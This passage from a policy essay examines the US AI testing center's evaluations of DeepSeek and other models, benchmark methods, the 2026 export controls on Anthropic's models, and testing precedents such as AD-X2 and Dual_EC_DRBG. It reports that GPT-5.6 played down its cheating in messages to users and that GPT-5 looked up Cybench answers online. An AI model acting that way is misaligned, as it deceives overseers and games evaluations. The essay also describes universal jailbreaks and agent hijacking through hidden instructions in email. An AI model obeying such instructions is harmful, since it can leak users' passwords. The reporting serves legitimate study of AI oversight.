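| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Gpt-oss is the closest American counterpart to V3.1 because both are free to download. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, rated the two about equal, at 139.6 for gpt-oss and 138.5 for V3.1. If the center had compared only downloadable models, it could not have announced that America dominated.

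Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" went further beyond the evidence, because the center had tested one Chinese developer and nobody else's foreign models.

The finding on cost is a milder case. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence concerned one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. On average, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 performance tests. It was a reasonable choice, since Epoch AI rated it somewhat above V3.1, but a result for one model doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

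The release also listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Its only adoption figure was a nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek models since January, with no American figure for comparison. It also omitted the rates behind the "12 times" figure for hijacking, so readers of the release couldn't tell whether the difference was 1% against 12% or 6% against 72%.

The security findings still hold despite this. The gap of 94% to 8% is large, and the center used DeepSeek's most secure model in the comparison, a choice that favored DeepSeek. The overstatement was mostly in the headings and the Secretary's quotation. This is consistent with political superiors adding the promotion while the testers did fairly ordinary work, although someone at NIST presumably wrote the headings.

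### How the center scored DeepSeek V4

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another downloadable model. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model the center had evaluated and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

The estimate uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

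*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. The center couldn't observe ability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so it found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

It then put the abilities on a scale like a chess rating, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 multiplies the odds by about 14. What that looks like in percentages depends on the task:

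| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, according to the scoring model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The same difference in ability nearly disappears on easy tasks.

The center estimated V4's lag in months by plotting the ability of each country's best models against their release dates, drawing a trend line through each set, and finding when the American frontier had reached V4's level. V4's ability was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

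### Three tests that produce most of the gap

For V4 itself the center published results on nine benchmarks. The last column below is GPT-5.5's lead over V4.

| Test (score in %) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
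| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |

GPT-5.5 leads by 4 points on average over the first six tests, about 35 over the last three, and about 14 over all nine. A writer could therefore have reported either near parity or a very large lead from the same set of scores, depending on which tests they included.

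Whether V4 beats Opus 4.6 depends on the choice of tests. V4 is slightly ahead over the first six tests and about 16 points behind over the last three. The center's measurements on the first six agree with DeepSeek's own data, which had put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6.

The center's weighting also favors GPT-5.5. When the center fitted its scoring model, it gave equal weight to each of five domains and then to each benchmark within a domain. Mathematics has three tests, so each counts for a fifteenth of the total, while ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each alone in their domain and count for a fifth. With those weights, GPT-5.5's average lead grows from 14 points to 20. This average is only a rough guide to the ability score, which the center computed from individual tasks.

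The weights are defensible because three high-school mathematics contests measure much the same thing, and counting each as heavily as the only cyber test would make the result mostly about mathematics. The lead also doesn't depend on any one domain. It is about 15 points without cyber, 17 without abstract reasoning, and 25 without mathematics.

### Why held-out tests may deserve more weight

Two of the three tests with wide gaps are held-out benchmarks. The center built PortBench, a software-rewriting test, and keeps it private. It also used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation owns and calls semi-private, because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

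V4 did well on public tests and badly on private ones, as it would have if it had seen public questions in training. The clearest comparison is within software engineering, where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. An honest tester who worried about contamination would give PortBench more weight and report a wide gap.

Contamination isn't the only possible cause. The widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI described as public in July. The difficult tests also leave more room for a gap, as the scoring model predicts, because no model can lead by much on a test where V4 already scores 97%.

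Comparing odds removes some of that effect. On the three tests with wide gaps, GPT-5.5's odds of success were between four and five times V4's. On SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 had plenty of room to score higher, its odds were only about one and a half times V4's. So ease alone doesn't explain why the two models look closer on the public tests. V4 may have seen similar questions in training, or it may be better at that kind of work than at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

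The center stated that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and had not picked tests after seeing the results. Outsiders have to take its word for this, because it did not point to a dated list that they could check. Even if the statement is true, the center could have chosen subjects in which it expected a wide gap, since the September report had already found the widest gaps in cyber and software engineering. But a tester who wanted a wide gap would have been unlikely to add three mathematics contests in which V4 was almost certain to do well.

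### The objections

The most technical criticism came from two analysts of open models, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They traced the large difference in ability scores to the same three tests and questioned each one. The center had run V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the scoring model to fill in the rest. PortBench was private. The center also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

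The cyber score is the least reliable of the three because it was estimated with a model that assumes one general ability, which would largely miss any unusual strength or weakness V4 has in hacking. But even if V4's true score were 42% instead of 32%, GPT-5.5's weighted average lead would fall only from 20 points to 18. The unusual scoring on ARC-AGI-2 applied to every model, so it probably did not bias the results against DeepSeek in particular.

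The two critics also objected to how the center ran its tests. The center gave each model a simple program for issuing commands and a fixed limit on text, whereas programmers use elaborate tools such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to work with. The critics cited Bun, a million-line software project that someone had moved from one programming language to another, as evidence that simple setups understate what models can do.

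That is a good reason to doubt the absolute scores. It less clearly explains the gap, since the American models worked under the same limits and might also improve with better tools. Of the two analysts, Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

The center took some care to get good results from the Chinese models. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4 and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond score to check for configuration errors. On the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt.

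Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, made a much broader attack on the September 2025 report. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argued that the report was industrial policy presented as security research. He pointed out that the center had found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models. He also complained that the center had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not.

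He is right that running a model locally removes the risk of sending prompts to a Chinese server, but the risk of hijacking remains. An agent running on a laptop can still send out the owner's passwords if it obeys an instruction hidden in an email, wherever its developer is based. The release did not claim to have found spyware, so that part of his rebuttal addresses the panic that followed online.

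Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is stronger. He wanted comparisons with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, because he suspected that weak safeguards came from being open and cheaply made, not from being Chinese. The center had included gpt-oss, which Hartford called "hilariously easy to jailbreak," but the release did not give separate security results for that model.

The center's later work supports him on nationality. In July 2026 it reported that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried ever succeeded against GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, some succeeded, and GLM-5.2 withstood fewer of these than the closed American models did. "Foreign" was evidently a poor label for the problem the testers found in DeepSeek.

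Contamination complicates his objection to private benchmarks. Outsiders can't check a private test, but they can't fully trust a public one either, because models may have trained on its questions. ARC-AGI-2 partly addresses this, because the center doesn't own it and GPT-5.5's lead there was almost the same as on the center's own PortBench.

### Other estimates of the gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that the center "likely has its own political agenda." It contrasted the center's chart, in which the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to widen, with an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap held fairly steady. The center's text said that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months and did not claim that the gap was widening.

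Others have also estimated the lag in months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quoted an estimate from DeepSeek's technical paper. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on two indexes.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and US frontier | About 8 |
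| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | About 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| DeepSeek, quoted by ChinaTalk | V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, with data to December 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 and US frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 and US frontier | 1.2 to 1.6 |

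Eight months is at the high end of the estimates for 2026, but not unusual compared with earlier ones. *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, an essay on an earlier model, put DeepSeek "likely about eight" months behind. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt wider than DeepSeek admitted. Brand and Lambert read Epoch AI's index as showing a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1.

DeepSeek's researchers had conceded a lag of three to six months, which also narrows the dispute. The center contrasted its estimate of eight months with DeepSeek's benchmark data, which suggested that V4 matched models about two months old, but did not mention the concession. Quoting it would have made the center's result look much less like an exposure of the company.

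Some of the remaining spread comes from differences in method. Epoch AI also uses item response theory, according to its *Methodology*, but applies it to whole benchmarks. As scaling01 describes it, Epoch AI estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The center's simpler version assumes that every task separates them equally well. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, by scaling01's count, and Chinese models do well on those.

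The shared method is also in some doubt. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that exam statistics were built for many test-takers and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. The 28-point margin that the center attached to V4's score doesn't account for this kind of doubt or for the choice of benchmarks.

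Estimates in percent are much more flattering to China than estimates in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Two models can be several months apart but differ by only a few percent, because scores bunch together on tests that are easy for both. American officials and Chinese newspapers will naturally prefer the measure that favors their own country.

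### Telling slant from an unwelcome result

The size of the gap can't show whether the center was biased, since an accurate report on a weaker model would also find one. A promoter of American AI wouldn't necessarily want a wide gap either. Lutnick used one to sell American products, but an official who wanted subsidies or lighter regulation might prefer a narrow one.

The direction of the center's optional choices is better evidence. In the September release, nearly all of them leaned the same way, as with the plural "comparable U.S. models", the unsupported line about adoption, and the leap from DeepSeek to all foreign AI. In the V4 report, they were mixed. The domain weights widened the gap, and the comparison with DeepSeek's data left out DeepSeek's own modest estimate. But the center included an unwelcome price finding in its main results. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven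 benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The center chose GPT-5.4 mini by removing American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. It then compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both had solved. A tester determined to show that American AI was cheaper could have loosened the filter until it got a more favorable result.

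Comparing reports can reveal a bias that is hard to see in a single report. In July the center dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 had done worst, and the estimated lag of the best Chinese model fell from eight months to six. GLM-5.2 was a newer model from a different company, so the change in tests may not explain the smaller lag, but an evaluator trying to show a wide gap would have kept ARC-AGI-2. The center also published an analysis of cheating in its own evaluations, which showed that GPT-5 had found answers to Cybench tasks online in three instances and that none of the DeepSeek models it checked had done so.

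Working with an outside partner makes it even harder to slant a report. UK AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3 achieved full control of its target in none of 41 browser-attack tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. They also reported that it completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and warned that its overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark. The British testers, who had no duty to secure American dominance, shared in the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind.

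None of the center's reports from September 2025 through July 2026 described a Chinese model that came first in the center's tests. Such a result would be the most revealing case for judging whether the center slants its reports. An unbiased tester would keep the same benchmarks and weights and put the result in the first line, as the center did when American models were ahead.

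## Whether findings change anything when the tester cannot block

Biased wording in a tester's findings does harm only if someone would have acted on neutral wording. A skeptic can therefore argue that the promotion mandate doesn't matter, because a tester without enforcement power has too little influence for its bias to matter. This view has some support. Transformer judged that the US center was "only peripherally involved" when the government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

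Findings from a tester that cannot block releases can still have an effect in four ways. A company can fix a flaw that the testers report privately, buyers and researchers can use what the testers publish, an agency with legal power can act on the testers' advice, and governments can build the results into laws and purchasing rules. The evidence is by far the strongest for private fixes.

### Flaws that companies fixed

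The US center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The process took longer before the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes several rounds in which UK AISI attacked the cyber safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them. The testers could read the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the AI monitor that enforced them.

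In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It often found them within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep all of its hacking ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so the fixes probably made jailbreaking harder but not impossible.

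Four private testing organizations also attacked OpenAI's safeguards for more than a month, and the company used over 700,000 GPU hours for automated attacks. It is hard to say how many of UK AISI's jailbreaks someone else would have found, but the institute still broke the safeguards in every round.

There is weaker evidence that testers' findings changed Anthropic's Fable 5. UK AISI's testers needed a few hours to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With about two more days, they sometimes got it through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete long attacks. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026. In its account of these tests, Anthropic promised to keep improving the model's safeguards but reported no specific fix.

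A tester that cannot block releases can get a company to change a product before launch, but it can't make the company wait until the work is finished.

A promotion mandate should seldom interfere with this kind of help, because a body that wants American AI to sell also has reason to want fewer weaknesses in it. The exception is a fix that has a drawback for the company. Later that June, Anthropic trained a stricter filter for Fable 5, and the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. A tester that cared about adoption might hesitate to press for such a filter, or might describe a serious weakness as minor.

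### The US center's absence from the cards

Transformer claims that these cards list multiple vulnerabilities from UK AISI and none from the US center. That is right for GPT-5.6, whose card does not name the center, and roughly right for Mythos and Fable. The table of contents in their shared card lists four sections for UK AISI and none for the US center, but "multiple" slightly overstates the findings, since the jailbreaks UK AISI described there all developed from one approach.

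The Americans appear to have done some testing, though the claim is easy to misread as evidence that they did none. A source told Axios that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. The center also seems to have tested Anthropic's model.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 does list a cyber evaluation by CAISI, next to one by UK AISI. The reported pause in the center's public reports began in June, before OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card. The pause may have covered contributions to company documents too, though nobody has confirmed that. The center may also have finished its work too late to be included. Each company decides what goes into its own card, so although a card can show that a tester found problems or other results, the lack of any reported findings doesn't show that there were none.

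By September, UK AISI was missing from one of these accounts as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names only private firms in its section on outside tests of the cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. That may well mean the safeguards had improved, but the firm was working under contract to Anthropic, and readers no longer had a government tester's result to compare with the firm's.

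### What published findings give buyers and researchers

UK AISI runs the same tests on rival companies' models, so its results are useful even when they appear in a company's own document. On the 32-step network attack also used to test Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, GPT-5.6 in seven and Mythos 5 in six. Ten attempts each are too few to rank GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, but the results show that two companies had reached about the same level.

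Some findings also have practical uses. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 could both attack small business networks with weak security once they had a way in, which gives the owners of such networks a reason to improve their security. It also found that GPT-5.6 often played down or omitted its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. Anyone who supervises the model by reading only its final messages could therefore miss much of the cheating.

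Researchers do use such results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, drew on UK AISI's tests and noted that some of Anthropic's headline results depended on internal methods that outsiders could not use. The US center's reports on Chinese models have also received citations and technical criticism.

There is much less evidence about buyers, and there are no sales figures to test Senator Budd's claim about businesses avoiding DeepSeek. The skeptic is right about this use of testing if buyers mostly ignore the reports, but if they read them, selective publication directly affects what they buy.

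### How the government restricted Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The summer's restrictions are the best test of whether advice to a more powerful agency matters. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to them. This covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

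The letter's legal basis was export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that runs export controls, can privately inform a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department had often sent such "is-informed" letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. According to Heal Security, a cybersecurity news site, Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. Freifeld, who reported on a copy of the letter for Reuters, confirmed that Lutnick warned of the technology reaching foreign military intelligence and named China and Russia.

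The government's request to OpenAI had no such legal basis. The White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said this was not its preferred way to release models. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The testing framework the president had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet, as Fortune (2026) noted.

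| Date, 2026 | What happened | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 requires a license | Commerce Secretary | Binding |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 goes only to approved partners | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a list of US organizations | Commerce Department | Partial lifting of the controls |
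| 30 June | Controls end for both models | Commerce Department | Full lifting of the controls |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 goes on general release | OpenAI, after tests by CAISI | None, according to the White House |

### What part the center's tests played

The accounts of the Anthropic decision conflict. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. On this account, a private company's report prompted the restriction rather than the center's tests.

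Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, gave a different account at a House hearing in July. When a member asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was a job for another part of the department, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

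Both accounts could be partly true. The center might have reported that the underlying model was highly capable at hacking and also that its safeguards were strong. The first finding would support Lutnick's concern about foreign intelligence services, and the second would fit the praise Anthropic later attributed to the center's staff. But Kessler had an obvious reason to point to a technical assessment, since the alternative explanation was a businessman's call. The center has not published its assessment, so outsiders can't check whether it supported the order.

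The timing favors Anthropic's version. If the government had approved the model by 9 June, something other than its own earlier tests probably changed its mind by 12 June.

The center's tests may have mattered more once the models were offline. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June in which Lutnick determined that suitable safeguards were in place. The government seems to have obtained this fix in under three weeks, possibly faster than a tester's advice alone would have.

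It may not have obtained the most useful fix, though. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. If they were right, the government took two models offline over a minor flaw. A published assessment from its own testers could have made that harder.

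A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. CAISI then did more testing, and the wide release followed a couple of weeks after the limited launch, about when Altman had hoped for it from the start. The timing therefore doesn't show that the center's approval allowed the release. A bad result might have delayed it further, but the center either found none or did not publish it.

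### A tester beside an enforcer

The center is still "without enforcement power", but the department's export bureau, which answers to the same secretary, effectively took two models off the market. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

These tools have limits. Export law governs who may receive a technology, so a company that could verify its users might keep serving Americans. The June order bars any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Members of Congress have questioned the new use of export law in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The most important limit here is that the bureau does not have to consult the center or follow its advice.

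Still, the episode weakens the skeptic's argument. If Kessler's answer is a fair guide, the bureau has almost no testers of its own, so it must rely on someone else's judgment of how dangerous a model is. If that judgment comes from the center, a promotional bias could do some of the same damage as lenient licensing at the Atomic Energy Commission. An official who softens a private briefing might persuade the bureau to leave a dangerous model alone.

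Promotion also came up when the controls ended. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so he described a safety decision and an industrial aim in the same sentence. But he had also just kept an American company's best products offline for more than two weeks, which a wish to promote the industry would not explain by itself.

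The threat of enforcement may also change what companies offer. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. The company presented this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but it had also just learned what action the department could take.

### Law and procurement

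Test results have had little visible effect on laws or government purchases so far. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that taking part in the White House's testing framework is voluntary. The public can't tell whether the center's advice to federal buyers has decided a purchase.

A draft bill that Transformer described could change this by having the center license independent auditors and requiring leading AI companies to use one. The companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, but the center would decide who was fit to inspect the industry, and lenient licensing would affect every later audit. Transformer also reported that UK AISI already feeds its work into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defense agency.

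### What a slanted public record would harm

If the center told a company's engineers everything it found but published only good news, the company could still make fixes like the one to ChatGPT Agent. But this would hurt those who rely on the published findings, such as a hospital choosing a model, a researcher comparing two companies, or a legislator deciding whether safeguards work.

The separation isn't complete, because publicity gives a company another reason to act. When OpenAI published UK AISI's finding that the safeguards had failed in every round, it could also say that it had worked on the specific jailbreaks. A company that expected the finding to stay secret would have less to lose by leaving a flaw in place when fixing it was expensive.

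Candid private advice also matters more than this division might suggest. A slanted public report can mislead thousands of readers, but some of them will check it. If a briefing to the export bureau is slanted, it may mislead only a few officials, but they could then make a binding decision that nobody else can check. Critics of the promotion mandate who look only at the center's publications may therefore miss the work where bias would do the most damage.

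### When "tested by government" reassures too much

Secrecy creates a further problem if people hear that the government tested a model and assume that it passed. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious problem, and that government testers examine all 100 and catch 16 of the faulty ones. If only the other 84 could be called "tested", about 5% of the models with that label would be faulty, compared with 20% if all 100 could.

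But all 100 companies can truthfully say that the government tested their models. If companies repair half of the 16 faulty models that the testers identify, 12 of the 100 still have a serious problem. A buyer who takes "tested" to mean "passed" will estimate the risk at 5% when it is 12%. If the companies repair nothing, the actual risk is 20%.

Officials have added to the confusion. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5. A week later, when Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official had a point legally, but a customer who heard both statements would have struggled to tell what government testing was supposed to establish.

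The clearest example of the risk came on 30 June, when Anthropic wrote in an announcement that CAISI's researchers had praised its safeguards. CAISI has published no report confirming or qualifying that praise, and it was reportedly under orders not to publish at the time. Anthropic did not mention in the announcement that UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours that same month.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. UK AISI had warned that its findings were interim and that the hours it took did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models, and Anthropic had since added the new filter. But UK AISI reported roughly how long its testers had worked, what they got the model to do and where they failed. Readers learned only that the American testers were impressed, and this came from Anthropic, which was selling the model.

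## What testers without enforcement power did in other fields

The AI testers are only a few years old and much of their work is secret, so their record doesn't clearly show which pressures bias findings. Older testers offer better evidence, because historians and review panels have examined what happened to their results, and researchers have studied this in one randomized experiment. Most of these testers had no promotion mandate, so the cases give some idea of how much bias arises without one.

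### The AD-X2 battery additive

The closest precedent comes from NIST, the US center's parent agency. In 1953 NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards and, as now, belonged to the Commerce Department. It could test a product but not ban one. It had tested about a hundred battery additives in 25 years, according to the magazine Physics Today. One of them, AD-X2, caused trouble. Pioneers Inc., a Californian company, advertised it as a way to make car batteries last longer. TIME reported that the bureau tested it three times and found it worthless each time.

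The finding mattered because an agency with more power acted on it. The Post Office canceled the company's mailing rights, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Astin and the Additive*. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, then took the company's side and forced out the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, in late March.

The historian of science Martin writes in *Acid Test* that Weeks saw the bureau's finding as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leaders there. In public, Weeks accused the bureau of not being "sufficiently objective". He cited field tests by a private laboratory, which he thought made customers' enthusiastic testimonials credible, and tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and his associates told reporters they would have asked Astin to resign even without the dispute, but *Physics Today* noted that Weeks's public statement was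 almost entirely about it.

On 3 April, employees arriving at the bureau found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. Dozens of scientific organizations condemned the firing. Weeks soon agreed to keep Astin for a few months, supposedly while looking for a successor. On 1 May, Astin told some 500 physicists why the bureau mattered to the country and deliberately spoke as its director, according to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024). TIME reported that Weeks gave in completely that August and called Astin "a member of my team".

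Weeks had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the tests. Its committee of eleven scientists called them "excellent" and found the data adequate to support the bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). By the time the committee reported, the protest had already led Weeks to give up on replacing Astin as director.

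This was an unusually clear case of promotional pressure, because the bureau took no money from Pioneers and could buy the additive without its cooperation. But it was the Secretary who wanted to help business, while the bureau's own task was measurement. The case therefore supports both critics of promotion, who can cite Weeks's motive, and those who blame political control, who can cite his power to fire the director.

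The bureau's staff don't seem to have softened their findings. One reason may be that Astin could defend the work by appealing to a single duty to measure accurately. A director who also has an official duty to "enhance U.S. innovation" would find that harder. This is the best argument from the case that the wording of a tester's mandate matters, though it is a guess about what would have happened under a different mandate.

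The legal position has changed little since 1953, but the conditions that rescued Astin are much less likely to recur. His bureau's conclusion about a product on public sale was already known, so scientists knew what they were defending and the Academy's committee could check it. If Weeks had ordered the bureau to stop publishing before it reported on AD-X2, the physicists might never have heard of the dispute. Nobody outside the government can say whether the two center directors who left in 2026 had an unwelcome finding to defend.

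### The Dual_EC_DRBG random-number standard

Fifty years later, under pressure from a different direction, the same institute published a method for generating random numbers that it should not have published. Computers need unpredictable numbers to create the secret keys that protect messages and payments, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method, called Dual_EC_DRBG, was one of several in a standard that NIST issued in 2006.

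NIST wrote the standard for federal agencies and could not make private companies use it. But NIST said that American industry and other countries had widely adopted its security standards. RSA Security, which sold encryption software, made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products.

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply a point on such a curve by a whole number, but practically impossible to look at the result and work out what the number was. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and does two things with it:

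- It calculates *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its "random" output.
- It calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. Suppose, however, that the person who chose them knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. She sees one block of output, which leaves out 16 of the coordinate's 256 bits, and tries all 65,536 ways of filling the gap. For the correct point, she multiplies by *d* and gets

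*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

That gives her the generator's next secret number. She can use a little more output to check which of her guesses was right, and then predict everything the generator will produce. Someone who doesn't know *d* can't do this or prove that anyone else can.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possibility in 2007. The points had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking codes. NIST left the method in the standard for another six years. In September 2013, news reports based on documents Edward Snowden leaked suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and reopened the standard for comment, according to a timeline by Kelsey (2015), one of NIST's cryptographers. It later removed the method.

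NIST's director asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine what had gone wrong. The committee convened a panel of experts and included their individual opinions in an appendix to its report, VCAT. The experts found procedural weaknesses that had let the algorithm into the standard despite concerns raised about its security.

The Register (2014) reported that NIST had lacked the qualified staff to spot and fix the problem. The committee wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and draw on universities and companies. It wrote that NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". The Register read this as a call to cut ties with the NSA, but the passage it quoted doesn't go that far. Cutting ties would also have required a new law, because Congress had directed NIST to consult agencies such as the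 NSA.

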